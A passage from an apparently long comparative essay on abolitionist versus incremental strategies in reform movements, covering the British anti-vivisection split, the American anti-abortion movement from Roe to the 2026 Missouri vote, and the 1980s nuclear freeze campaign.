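Cobbe left with many of the oldest members. Her will still left the society £10,000, and she wanted the money to go to a body that would never settle for less than abolition. She first asked the London Anti-Vivisection Society to pledge to promote nothing short of abolition in Parliament. It refused, although it had worked for total prohibition since the 1870s. So in June 1898 she launched the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV) in Bristol, as a federation of local branches.

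### What the two societies obtained

Cobbe died in 1904, and the British Union soon broke her rule. In 1906 it gave the Home Secretary a petition with more than 400,000 signatures for a bill to ban experiments on dogs, which would still have allowed experiments on every other species. Unlike Coleridge's checks, the bill would have forbidden one class of experiments outright instead of regulating how licensed people carried them out, a distinction that campaigners for farm animals later also argued over. But the pledge that Cobbe had demanded from the London society made no exception for such partial bans.

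| Year | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | Total prohibition | Lost in the Commons, 83 to 222 |
| 1879 | Total prohibition | Lost in the Lords, 16 to 97 |
| 1883 | Total prohibition | Opponents talked it out |
| 1913 | Ban on experiments on dogs | Passed second reading, then a committee voted 13 to 12 to allow experiments under anaesthetic |
| 1919 | Ban on experiments on dogs | Passed second reading, then the government ordered its MPs to defeat it |
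| 1922, 1924, 1930 | BUAV bills to keep National Insurance money out of vivisection | Medical MPs denied them time |
| 1927 | Ban on experiments on dogs | Lost at second reading, despite a petition with a million signatures |

The bills for dogs twice passed a second reading, which no bill for total prohibition had done. This is some evidence for Coleridge's view of Parliament, though dogs were also the animals that voters cared about most. One limited measure, the Dogs Act of 1906, did become law. It banned giving or selling strays to laboratories, but dealers easily evaded it. In the mid-1920s University College London used 1,147 dogs in two years, some of them stolen pets. The British Union paid for a prosecution of one of the college's professors in 1926, and lost.

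Coleridge's society had no more legal success. In 1903 he read out an account of jokes and laughter during experiments at University College, and the physiologist William Bayliss sued him for libel and won. A second Royal Commission sat from 1906 to 1912, endorsed the existing system and recommended little more than a new committee to advise on licences.

The two camps mostly worked separately. In 1909 gradualists and abolitionists held rival international congresses in England. Bates describes the movement's work between the wars as uncoordinated, and he thinks its divisions helped the Research Defence Society, which physiologists had set up in 1908 to defend animal experiments.

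They probably did help, but money was not the movement's problem. In 1921 the Research Defence Society's yearly income was less than a single anti-vivisection society spent on stationery. The defenders of animal experiments won because the British Medical Association backed them and a few dozen MPs with medical or scientific training could block a bill. A united movement would have met the same obstacle. Four members of the Labour cabinet of 1924, including the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had supported a league for total abolition before the war, but none acted on that support in office.

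### How the number of experiments moved

Animal experiments multiplied under the Act of 1876. By the time of the second Royal Commission, one cancer charity alone was carrying out 8,600 a year. Bates concludes that the Act did nothing to reduce the use of animals, though it was stricter than any other law in Europe. He credits public pressure with one success, the curbing of painful demonstrations for students. In the 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane offered £100 for proof of a cruel demonstration within the previous ten years, and nobody claimed the money.

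The 1876 Act lasted until Parliament replaced it with the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which still licenses experiments. The law now permits the use of animals only where no alternative exists, and requires researchers to use as few as possible and minimise their suffering.

The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) counts 2.54 million procedures in 2025, down from 2.64 million the year before and the lowest number under the 1986 Act. The total fell from 1987 to 2001, rose to a peak in 2015 and has mostly fallen since. Nearly half of the 2025 figure, 1.22 million, came from breeding genetically altered animals, so the total is not directly comparable with Edwardian counts of experiments. Although the total fell in 2025, experimental procedures on dogs rose by 9 percent to 2,889, and those on monkeys and other primates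 by 15 percent to 2,236. The campaign group Naturewatch, in *Still too many animals are suffering for science* (2026), complained that the total was falling "far too slowly".

The decline in animal experiments is hard to credit to either side of the 1898 quarrel. The number of experiments rose for decades while one society asked for lesser measures and the other for abolition, and it has both risen and fallen under the 1986 Act. The Home Office attributes the level to scientific priorities, the economy and new technologies. Campaigners may have influenced some of those priorities, but one cannot tell how much from the totals.

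### The strategy of 2025

In November 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government (2024–2026) published *Replacing animals in science*, a plan to end the use of animals in research "in all but exceptional circumstances". The plan promises easier access to existing test data and a national centre to validate alternative methods, such as tissue grown from human cells and computer models that predict toxicity. Plant Based News' *UK Science Minister Proposes Plan To Replace Animal Testing* puts the funding at £75 million. Animal research will continue wherever no reliable alternative exists.

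Both of Cobbe's societies survive. The National Anti-Vivisection Society works alongside its international arm, Animal Defenders International, and concentrates on replacing animals with other methods. The British Union is now Cruelty Free International, which still campaigns to abolish all animal testing but also certifies products made without it. Although Cobbe founded the society to resist measures short of abolition, in *Government launches bold new plan to replace animal testing* it applauded one such measure, the government's strategy, as "a strong early step" and said that success would depend on delivery.

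Defenders of animal research welcomed it too. Understanding Animal Research's *Government publishes alternatives strategy* called it "a workable plan" that would not undermine existing research, and the organisation's spokesperson did not expect to live to see the use of animals phased out. The two groups can agree for now because the strategy makes each reduction depend on a working alternative. They are likely to disagree again over what counts as an exceptional circumstance.

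The form of this policy is closer to Coleridge's approach, since it proceeds by steps and keeps abolition, or something close to it, as a distant aim. Abolitionists can fairly say that they kept that aim in public view, and the strategy lists "mounting societal pressure" among the reasons for change. But it gives more space to advances in genomics, cell culture and artificial intelligence. When Cobbe and Coleridge were campaigning, they had no other way of testing drugs to offer a Home Secretary.

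## The American anti-abortion movement: incremental laws or total prohibition

In 1973 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion, which made most state laws against it unenforceable. Members of the movement that formed to reverse the ruling have argued ever since about which lesser laws to accept on the way to a general ban. They call people who accept such laws "incrementalists". Since about 2010 a smaller group has called itself "abolitionist", after the antislavery campaigners who demanded immediate emancipation. It rejects laws that restrict only some abortions and wants abortion treated as homicide, with penalties for the woman as well as the doctor. Most incrementalists are also abolitionists in the wider sense, because they hope to end nearly all abortion.

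### The Hatch amendment

Opponents of abortion first tried to amend the Constitution. The National Committee for a Human Life Amendment, a lobbying group, counts more than 330 such proposals in Congress since 1973. A typical one gave every human being a right to life from fertilisation, which would have outlawed abortion in every state. In April 1976 the Senate voted 47 to 40 against taking one up.

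After the 1980 elections gave Republicans the presidency and the Senate, the movement could expect a serious vote and had to decide what to ask for. In 1981 Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah proposed a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress and the states restrict or prohibit abortion, but would not itself have banned anything. The text, given in Human Life Action's *Human Life Amendment Highlights*, began "A right to abortion is not secured by this Constitution" and let a stricter state law prevail over a federal one.

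Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina preferred an ordinary bill, which needed only a majority in each house, whereas Hatch's constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of both houses and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. Helms's bill would have permanently ended federal funding of abortion and declared that human life begins at conception. The declaration had no legal force, but his supporters hoped it would encourage lawsuits that led the Supreme Court to reconsider Roe.

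| Organisation | Hatch amendment | Helms's bill |
|---|---|---|
| National Right to Life Committee | For | For |
| Moral Majority | For | For |
| Christian Action Council | Against | For |
| March for Life | Against | For |
| Life Amendment Political Action Committee | Against | For |

The Catholic bishops also endorsed the Hatch amendment in November 1981. According to Overman (1981), in *Subcommittee OKs Hatch Amendment*, the directors of the National Right to Life Committee, the movement's main national federation, endorsed it by 30 votes to 24, and the losing side issued a minority report complaining that the amendment did not recognise "preborn human beings" as persons. Nellie Gray, who ran the March for Life, objected that the country's highest law ought to protect everyone from fertilisation onward. Paul Brown of the Life Amendment Political Action Committee predicted that the amendment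 would fail, and that if Congress did pass it, most of the movement would work to defeat it.

John Willke, the president of the National Right to Life Committee, replied that Hatch's proposal could pass if the whole movement supported it, and that no other proposal could. He and his allies called it a first step. Brown's side could also call Hatch's proposal unrealistic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (3)* noted in February 1982 that many activists thought the amendment was sure to fail because of the two-thirds rule.

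Both proposals failed. Helms attached his measure to a bill on the national debt, and it fell one vote short in mid-September 1982 after a filibuster, as Christianity Today's *Down Go the Abortion and School Prayer Bills* (1982) reported. Hatch withdrew his amendment the same month for lack of support. In 1983 he reintroduced only its opening sentence, a change that Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri had recommended. On 28 June the Senate voted 49 in favour and 50 against, with one senator voting "present", which left the amendment short of the 67 votes it needed.

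Time's *Congress shies from abortion and other hot social issues* blamed the defeats of 1982 partly on bickering within the movement. That is plausible for Helms's bill, which lost by a single vote, although the House would still have had to pass it. The Hatch amendment fell 18 votes short, and unity among its supporters probably would not have closed that gap. It attracted more senators than the stricter proposal of 1976, but the milder wording may not be the reason, because elections had changed the Senate in between.

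The National Right to Life Committee survived the quarrel, though some of its officers had joined groups opposed to Hatch in signing a letter, now in the Reagan Library, that backed Helms's measure. The American Life Lobby also signed. Judie Brown had founded it after leaving the committee, where she had been public relations director.

### How partial laws were supposed to bring down Roe

Because an amendment looked unlikely, most of the established groups concentrated on laws that the courts might allow. They already had one success in Representative Henry Hyde's measure cutting off most federal money for abortions, which Congress had passed every year since 1976 (Time, *The Battle over Abortion*). The measure reduced poor women's access to abortion without contradicting Roe, which had not covered who should pay.

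State legislatures went further, passing waiting periods, parental consent rules, building and staffing standards for clinics, bans on particular procedures, and eventually bans after a given week of pregnancy. Each law was meant to prevent some abortions immediately and to serve as a test case. Clinics would sue, and the Supreme Court would have to strike the law down or interpret Roe more narrowly to save it. If the Court upheld the law, other states could copy it and legislators could try something stricter.

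The incremental strategy worked in part. In *Webster* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld several Missouri restrictions on abortion, and the Catholic bishops then urged states to pass more. They also asked opponents of abortion not to attack "each other over questions of political strategy" (*Catholic Bishops' Reaction to Supreme Court Ruling*, Los Angeles Times). In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court upheld a 24-hour waiting period but refused to overturn *Roe*. In 2007, it upheld a federal ban on one method of late abortion, which the law called "partial-birth abortion".

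The second part of the strategy was to replace the judges. In another letter held by the Reagan Library, Willke was already recommending a candidate to the officials who chose Reagan's federal judges. Anti-abortion groups also worked to elect presidents who would appoint opponents of Roe and senators who would confirm them.

André Gorz would have recognised this as an attempt at non-reformist reform, since its supporters meant each law to make the next one easier. In Missouri the restrictions seem to have greatly reduced abortions within the state even before any ban. The number recorded there fell from 5,772 in 2011 to 150 in 2021, according to WFAE's *'Abortion as Homicide' Debate in South Carolina Exposes GOP Rift* (2026). But many Missouri women went to clinics in other states, so the number who had abortions fell by much less.

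### The abolitionist objection

Self-described abolitionists think incremental laws concede that abortion may be legal. A law that requires a woman to wait 24 hours, for example, allows her to have an abortion after the wait. Burkey's *Moving Beyond Regulationism* calls the established approach "regulationism" for this reason. Abolitionists make the same criticism of bans with exceptions, because such bans protect some fetuses but not others.

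The abolitionists' argument is religious as well as tactical. They hold that God requires people to stop a sin immediately and completely, and that officials must enforce a total ban on abortion even if the Supreme Court forbids one. Evidence that waiting periods reduce abortions therefore does little to persuade them to support such laws.

The group grew up largely among Southern Baptists, the biggest Protestant denomination in the country. Silberman's *The Rise and Progress of Abortion Abolitionism in the Southern Baptist Convention* traces it to a few members of a church in Norman, Oklahoma, who had met to discuss supporting the existing anti-abortion movement. In June 2021 an Oklahoma pastor, Bill Ascol, submitted a resolution to the denomination's annual meeting calling for abolition "without exception or compromise". The resolutions committee declined it, but the delegates overruled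 the committee and brought it to the floor.

The Southern Baptist Convention's resolution *On Abolishing Abortion* objects that earlier laws set rules for "when, where, why, and how" to obtain an abortion, "thereby legally sanctioning" it. Opponents replied that this would discredit every partial ban the denomination had supported. The draft declared that Southern Baptists would "not embrace an incremental approach to ending abortion". According to Baptist and Reflector's *Abortion, Sex Abuse, Racism, Christian Unity Addressed in Diverse Resolutions*, delegates added the word "alone" after "approach" and then adopted the resolution.

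The amendment let incrementalists keep supporting partial laws as long as they also worked for abolition, which removed much of what the abolitionists had wanted. The resolution did not bind individual churches, but incrementalists were alarmed that delegates had endorsed the claim that earlier laws "legitimize or regulate abortion". Before the next annual meeting, the theologian Denny Burk wrote a blog post, *An Appeal to Southern Baptists to Support the Pro-Life Cause*, accusing abolitionists of tackling their own teammates just as Roe was about to fall. In 2022 the abolitionists asked the denomination to call for the prosecution of women who had abortions. The denomination instead passed a resolution supporting "abortion-vulnerable women", as The Conversation's *The history of Southern Baptists shows they have not always opposed abortion* recounts.

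### Louisiana House Bill 813

On 2 May 2022 a leaked draft opinion showed that the Supreme Court justices were about to overturn *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about Mississippi's ban on abortion after 15 weeks. Two days later a Louisiana House committee voted 7 to 2 for House Bill 813, sponsored by Representative Danny McCormick.

The bill would have applied the state's homicide law from fertilisation, exposing women who had abortions to a murder charge. It would also have required the state to ignore federal rulings against the bill and allowed legislators to remove state judges who blocked it. Louisiana Right to Life and its allies spent the following week lobbying Republicans to stop the bill.

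WWNO's *After abortion-as-murder bill is gutted, Louisiana lawmaker pulls amended proposal before vote* (2022) reports that Representative Alan Seabaugh apologised to the House for letting the bill through committee, where he had answered "Absolutely" in the roll-call vote. He proposed replacing its contents with penalties for doctors only, taken from a Senate bill that the established groups preferred. The House agreed on 12 May by 65 votes to 26, and McCormick withdrew the amended bill.

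That same day, about 75 leaders of anti-abortion organisations published an open letter to every US state legislator. The signatories included Carol Tobias of National Right to Life, Marjorie Dannenfelser of the Susan B. Anthony List, which raises money for anti-abortion candidates, and the head of the Catholic bishops' committee on abortion. They wrote that "any measure seeking to criminalize or punish women is not pro-life". Decision Magazine's *Pro-Life Leaders Sign Letter Denouncing Prosecution of Post-Abortive Women* reports that they timed the letter for the Louisiana vote.

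Both sides in Louisiana opposed legal abortion, but they disagreed over whom to punish. The state already had a 2006 law that would ban nearly all abortions from fertilisation as soon as Roe fell, with no exception for rape or incest. The established groups agreed with McCormick that abortion kills a person, so they needed a separate reason to exempt the woman from punishment. The reason given in the letter was that she is also a victim of the abortion industry. The political scientist Alisa Von Hagel, quoted in Route Fifty's *Pushback on Louisiana's Scuttled Abortion Bill Reveals a Limit* (2022), dates this "love them both" message to the mid-1990s, when the movement was trying to improve its image after years of aggressive protests at clinics.

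The Louisiana Family Forum said it shared McCormick's goal, but its president wrote in *Louisiana Family Forum Statement on HB813* (Mills, 2022) that the bill was not "the right manner nor is it the right time".

### Why the Court overturned Roe

On 24 June 2022, the Court held in *Dobbs* that the Constitution contains no right to abortion and left the matter to elected legislators, roughly as Hatch's one-sentence amendment would have done in 1983. The incrementalists had achieved their main legal aim, but it isn't clear how much their laws contributed.

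The main rival explanation is judicial appointments. In 1992 five justices, all appointed by Republican presidents, declined to overturn Roe. The majority of five that overturned it in 2022 included all three justices appointed by Donald Trump. Much of this was luck. Antonin Scalia died in 2016 and Senate Republicans kept his seat open until after that year's election, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg died weeks before the 2020 election. If a Democratic president had filled either vacancy, Roe would probably have survived in some form.

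Incrementalists can reply that the appointments were part of their strategy. Their organisations had worked for decades to elect presidents and senators who would put opponents of Roe on the Court. They can fairly claim some of the credit, though conservative lawyers who disliked the Court's past rulings for other reasons had also worked to get the same judges appointed.

The argument for the partial laws themselves is weaker. Mississippi's 15-week ban gave the Court a suitable case, but five justices prepared to overturn Roe could have done so in a case about a total ban. A partial law also gave the Court the option of upholding the ban without overturning Roe, which Chief Justice John Roberts preferred. But the abolitionists' warning that such laws would entrench legal abortion proved wrong in the states that passed the most of them, many of which banned abortion as soon as the Court allowed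 it.

### Bills and votes since Dobbs

Abolitionists and incrementalists disagreed about the final law before *Dobbs*, as the Southern Baptist vote shows. The disagreement had little practical effect while *Roe* stood, because the courts would have blocked a total ban. After *Dobbs*, states could enforce bans, so legislators had to decide on exceptions and penalties.

Legislators in at least 15 states introduced bills in the 2024 and 2025 sessions to treat abortion as homicide, according to a count by the advocacy group Pregnancy Justice, cited by WFAE. None became law. In South Carolina, a bill with prison terms of up to 30 years for women stalled in a Senate subcommittee in November 2025 after four of the panel's six Republicans refused to vote. In many of the state's districts, the Republican primary decides the seat, which gives legislators a reason to sponsor such bills even when most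 voters oppose them.

The pattern continued in 2026:

- In January the Arizona House gave preliminary approval to a bill on "partial-birth abortion" whose statement of intent rejects exempting women from liability. The statement would not create a penalty by itself, as the Arizona Capitol Times' *Abortion restrictions* (2026) explains.
- In February Steven Holt, a Republican legislator in Iowa, refused to send an abolitionist bill to a subcommittee because it would "throw women in jail". His remarks appear in Abortion, Every Day's *A Year Without Adriana Smith* (2026), a newsletter that supports abortion rights.
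- In May two North Carolina Republicans proposed a constitutional amendment to protect embryos from fertilisation. The same newsletter, in Abortion, Every Day's *North Carolina Bill Would Legalize Killing Abortion Providers and Advocates* (2026), gave it almost no chance of passing, but noted that abolitionists had got their demand for "equal protection" into the Texas Republican platform.

The conflict was most public in Missouri. Voters had put abortion rights into the state constitution in 2024 with 51.6 percent of the vote. Republican legislators then placed Amendment 3 on the ballot for November 2026. It would have restored a ban on abortion, with exceptions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, and rape or incest in the first 12 weeks. It would also have banned gender-transition treatment for minors, which the campaign advertised more heavily than the part on abortion.

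Abolish Abortion Missouri urged people to vote no on Amendment 3. Its director, Wes Scroggins, objected that the amendment's exceptions permitted "what God forbids if it leads to a greater good", according to KCUR's *Anti-abortion divide could complicate Missouri Amendment 3 campaign to reinstate ban* (2026). Supporters answered that the amendment was the strongest law Missouri voters might accept, and that defeating it would leave the much broader abortion right of 2024 in place. Tom Estes, a leader of the yes campaign, circulated a graphic that put the abolitionists' logo beside Planned Parenthood's.

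Abolitionists also argued that the earlier ban had failed. In 2023, while nearly all abortion was illegal in Missouri, about 11,600 residents had abortions in Kansas and Illinois, and others got abortion pills by post. State senator Mike Moon concluded that women needed to face legal consequences. Darin Chappell, a Republican who supported the amendment, asked him how the state could enforce that without watching the mail and tracking women who travelled. Moon denied wanting such surveillance, but his remedy would be hard to enforce without it. Still, the figures show the limits of a ban that punishes only doctors inside the state.

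Voters rejected Amendment 3 by about 55 percent to 45. The abolitionists probably did not decide the result. Their movement is small, and changing the outcome would have required about one voter in twenty to vote no only because the ban was too weak. The other opponents received over $26 million in large donations, compared with $6.7 million for the yes side, according to KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026).

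By November 2026, thirteen states had banned nearly all abortions and four more had banned them after about six weeks, according to an ABC News tally in The Pulse of NH's *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'*. Yet Dannenfelser acknowledges that abortions have increased nationwide since *Dobbs*, which she blames on pills sent by mail.

Her organisation, now called Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America, therefore wants the federal drug regulator to suspend the rules that let doctors prescribe the pills remotely. After heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, it urged senators to delay confirming Heidi Overton, the nominee to run the agency, until the Trump administration agreed. Mother Jones' *Battered by the midterms, abortion foes turn the screws on the GOP* (2026) points out that Overton opposes abortion too. Dannenfelser also rejects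 the position many Republicans adopted after *Dobbs*, that states should decide whether to allow abortion. The established groups still oppose penalties for women, but they no longer think returning the issue to state legislatures is enough.

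## The nuclear freeze movement, 1980 to 1987

In the late 1970s pacifists led much of the small American movement against nuclear weapons. They wanted every country to give up the bomb. As a first step, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, and several allied groups asked the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, advised them to ask both countries to stop together. She said "the great majority of the American people" would agree with this request, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

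Buxton in 1833 and Cobbe in 1876 had to decide whether to accept a weak government bill. The freeze was a partial measure that the movement itself proposed and the government fought.

### What the Call would have stopped

Forsberg and three peace organisations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry them.

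Without tests, neither country could have had much confidence in a new warhead or missile. A halt to production would have stopped factories from building more weapons of existing designs, and a halt to deployment would have kept finished weapons out of silos, submarines and bomber bases. The best-known American weapon that a freeze would have stopped was the MX, a ten-warhead missile then in development. Weapons already in service would have remained in service. "Mutual" meant that neither country had to stop unless the other did, and "verifiable" meant that each could check on the other. Satellites and seismographs could already detect most deployments and underground explosions, but factories were harder to watch.

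Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would leave neither side behind and open the way to deep cuts or even elimination. The idea was also easy to explain. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), a sympathetic look back at the campaign, summed it up as "We stop where we are -- together."

People who believed in nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that is supposed to prevent an attack, had their own reason to support a freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building "counterforce" weapons, which were accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. A government that expects to lose its missiles may decide to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, and the alarm could be false. In 1980, President Carter's administration warned Congress that the Soviet Union might respond to new American missiles in this way.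 The physicists Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel quoted the warning in *The Nuclear Freeze* (1983) and supported a freeze because it would stop the counterforce race. *The best point about the freeze*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, went further. It argued that the types of warheads the superpowers deployed mattered, but that having several thousand more or fewer than their current total of over 15,000 strategic warheads would hardly affect the chance of war.

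A Quaker and a nuclear strategist could sign the same freeze petition while disagreeing about whether anyone should have the bomb. The Quaker saw the freeze as a step toward abolition, which made it what André Gorz would have called a non-reformist reform. The strategist might have been content to keep the frozen arsenals for good. They could put off that argument until there was a freeze.

### Who joined, and what they fought about

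Forsberg wanted the campaign to look respectable. Pacifists and other longtime critics of the military ran its first national conference, in March 1981, but they agreed on a strategy to win over mainstream voters. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St. Louis. Randy Kehler, the campaign's first national coordinator, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War. Wittner describes him as clean-cut and good at building consensus.

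Arms-control professionals gave the campaign technical credibility. Forsberg testified at a hearing of the Federation of American Scientists that also included the physicist Richard Garwin and former officials of the CIA and the government's arms-control agency. These professionals were used to negotiating limits on particular weapons, and most had no interest in abolishing nuclear weapons. Members of Congress, who needed a text that could win a majority, joined in March 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution.

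The older peace groups had dropped their demand for unilateral American action to win broader support. That made it harder for opponents to accuse them of disarming only the United States, but it also meant that either Moscow or Washington could block a freeze. A campaigner who wanted to stop the MX missile now had to explain why the United States should cancel it before the Soviet Union had agreed to anything.

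New missiles in Europe made this difficulty worse. In the same month as Forsberg's speech, NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate with Moscow. Its main justification was the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that had entered service in late 1977 and that many in the alliance saw as a potential first-strike weapon, according to the Wilson Center. European protesters wanted their governments to refuse the American missiles outright. Americans who supported the protesters were again asking for a unilateral step. Those who held out for a mutual agreement risked waiting until the missiles had arrived, as the first did in late 1983.

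Campaigners also disagreed about breaking the law. The sociologist Kelsy Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, describes radicals who broke into weapons sites, poured their own blood on the weapons and beat them with hammers. Moderates preferred polite lobbying for small cuts in weapons spending and feared that such protests would drive away the elected officials who had begun to listen. According to Kretschmer, distrust grew and progress stalled as the two wings fought for control. *Moral Witness and Political Pragmatism in U.S. Peace Movements* (2025) treats symbolic protest and work alongside institutional politics as the two basic strategies of American peace movements, so the dispute was not unique to the freeze movement.

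The movement's longest argument was over how many issues to take on. Many new recruits were worried about nuclear war and little else. Radical pacifists thought a freeze would treat a symptom and leave the causes of war untouched. Mobilization for Survival, the umbrella group that Forsberg had addressed, had already had a similar fight when local environmental groups became its majority and shifted its attention towards nuclear power.

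The dispute peaked in the June 12 Coalition, which peace groups formed to plan a demonstration in New York during a 1982 United Nations meeting on disarmament. One side wanted to use the demonstration to connect nuclear weapons to other injustices, while the other wanted it to be only about the freeze. Patrick Lacefield, who belonged to several of the member groups, thought a coalition could include people with any view on Cuba or abortion but could not campaign on everything at once. The eventual theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", seems like a compromise.

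In a 1993 study, the sociologist Robert Benford examined quarrels of this kind among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. He called them "frame disputes", or disagreements about how to interpret a problem and present it to others. The groups disagreed about what was driving the arms race, what to do about it, and how to present the case persuasively to outsiders. In Kretschmer's summary, Benford found that conflict was inevitable once the groups ranged from moderate to radical. Those at the two ends had the worst disputes, both internally and with other groups, and eventually collapsed. The study covered only one city, though. The national movement was also shrinking by the mid-1980s, so some of these groups might have collapsed even without the disputes.

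### The campaign at its height

Supporters in western Massachusetts first put the freeze on local ballots in November 1980, sooner than the movement's leaders wanted, and 59 of the 62 towns that voted approved it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings also approved it.

Nearly a million people joined the New York demonstration on 12 June 1982, the largest political rally in American history until then. The leaders' squabbling does not seem to have reduced turnout. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

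That autumn, about a third of the national electorate could vote on freeze referendums, which were held in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. The freeze won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the other places. Across five polls in 1983, support averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze, as had the main trade union federation and most large churches.

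Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 promising to build up American forces. His communications director, David Gergen, later recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defence programme. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to organise speeches against the freeze. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign. The FBI had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

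These were remarkable results for an organisation less than three years old. But the proposed halt would bind both countries, so a person could vote yes and still want the United States to keep building until the Soviet Union agreed to stop. Until 1983, few politicians had to choose between the freeze and a particular American weapon.

### The House resolution and the MX

The first attempt in the House of Representatives failed by two votes. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reports that seven Republicans had helped the resolution through committee in June 1982. When it reached the full House in August, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, proposed a substitute that called for equal and "sharply reduced" forces, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls.

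| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a freeze resolution | 26 to 9 |
| 5 August 1982 | House replaces it with Broomfield's text | 204 to 202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House passes a new freeze resolution, with amendments | 278 to 149 |
| 20 July 1983 | House rejects a proposal to remove the money for buying MX missiles | 207 to 220 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate sets aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | 58 to 40 |

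The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Broomfield's text resembled a plan by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, and that Reagan had endorsed a similar one. These plans would have allowed a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. Until they agreed on the cuts, both could keep building weapons. Opponents of an immediate halt could therefore tell voters that they too supported a freeze.

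Freeze supporters tried again in the new Congress, where the Democrats had more seats. The House spent 42 hours over six days on the resolution, according to Robert Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Henry Hyde, whose measure had cut off federal money for most abortions, led the opposition. His side asked what would be frozen. Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion*, which is hostile to the movement, claims that supporters had to produce a fifty-page paper explaining why the air force could replace the engines of an old B-52 bomber but not its wings. The story may have been exaggerated over time, but the difficulty was real, because a treaty, unlike a slogan, would have to define where maintenance ended and a new weapon began.

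In March the House refused to exempt Reagan's build-up or to make the freeze optional, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. But the text that passed in May was much weaker than Forsberg's Call. According to Voteview's summary, it still called for an immediate freeze but let negotiators decide "when and how" to achieve one. It also directed them to maintain equal overall nuclear capabilities. Since Reagan claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead, he could argue that this required more American weapons before a freeze. The text exempted submarines, though not the missiles they carried.

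The most damaging amendment came from Elliott Levitas, a Democrat from Georgia. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that under it, any freeze would lapse unless the two countries followed it with reductions within a specified time. A government that preferred to build weapons could therefore end the freeze by refusing to agree on cuts, though the deadline might have appealed to abolitionists, who had seen the freeze as a step towards reductions.

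Reagan called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome" in a statement published by the Reagan Library, though he still opposed the resolution. The resolution was not binding, the Senate was unlikely to pass it, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it.

Less than three weeks later, on 24 May, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a panel Reagan had appointed to rescue the MX. The commission had proposed putting 100 of the missiles in existing silos, developing a smaller missile with a single warhead, and continuing arms talks. Reagan thanked members of both parties in another statement held by the Reagan Library. In July the House voted again to keep the money for the MX, with 220 members in favor. Only 149 members had voted against the freeze in May, and no more than eight had missed that vote, so at least 60 of the 220 must have supported the freeze.

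Members could defend voting for both the freeze resolution and the MX missile. The resolution called for the president to negotiate a mutual halt and did not require Congress to cancel any weapons in the meantime. The administration also argued that the MX would give the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. A representative whose district had voted for the freeze could therefore please freeze supporters with the May vote and avoid looking weak on defence with the July vote.

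The campaign had earlier seemed able to stop the missile. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for immediate production. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze movement with provoking it. But they noted that Congress had only held up the money, a distinction that mattered in the votes of 1983.

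### Build-down

Early in 1983 two senators, the Republican William Cohen and the Democrat Sam Nunn, began to promote another partial offer, a "build-down" in which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. If the United States put 1,000 new warheads on MX missiles, for example, it would have to remove 2,000 others. The arsenals would shrink while both countries kept modernising them.

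Build-down could look better than a freeze to someone who simply wanted fewer nuclear weapons, since a freeze would have removed none. Feiveson and von Hippel thought it was much worse, because the two countries would scrap old, inaccurate weapons and keep the new ones that threatened each other's silos. Forsberg had brought together people who disliked the number of weapons and people who disliked the type, and build-down gave the first group what they wanted at the expense of the second. It also gave moderate senators and representatives a respectable reason to stop supporting the freeze. When campaigners later asked AI companies to stop, the companies similarly offered to slow down.

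Reagan added a version of build-down to his negotiating position in October 1983, partly to keep the support of moderates whose votes he needed for the MX. At the end of that month the Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment. Build-down probably reduced support for the amendment, but Republicans controlled the Senate and might well have defeated it anyway. The Soviet Union abandoned the arms talks before the end of the year, after the American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and build-down never took effect.

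### Decline and merger

The Democrats put the freeze in their platform in 1984, and Reagan then won 49 states. News coverage of the freeze had already fallen sharply after 1983. The movement had planned its campaign in stages, ending with electoral politics in 1984, and it had little to offer its members when the election went badly.

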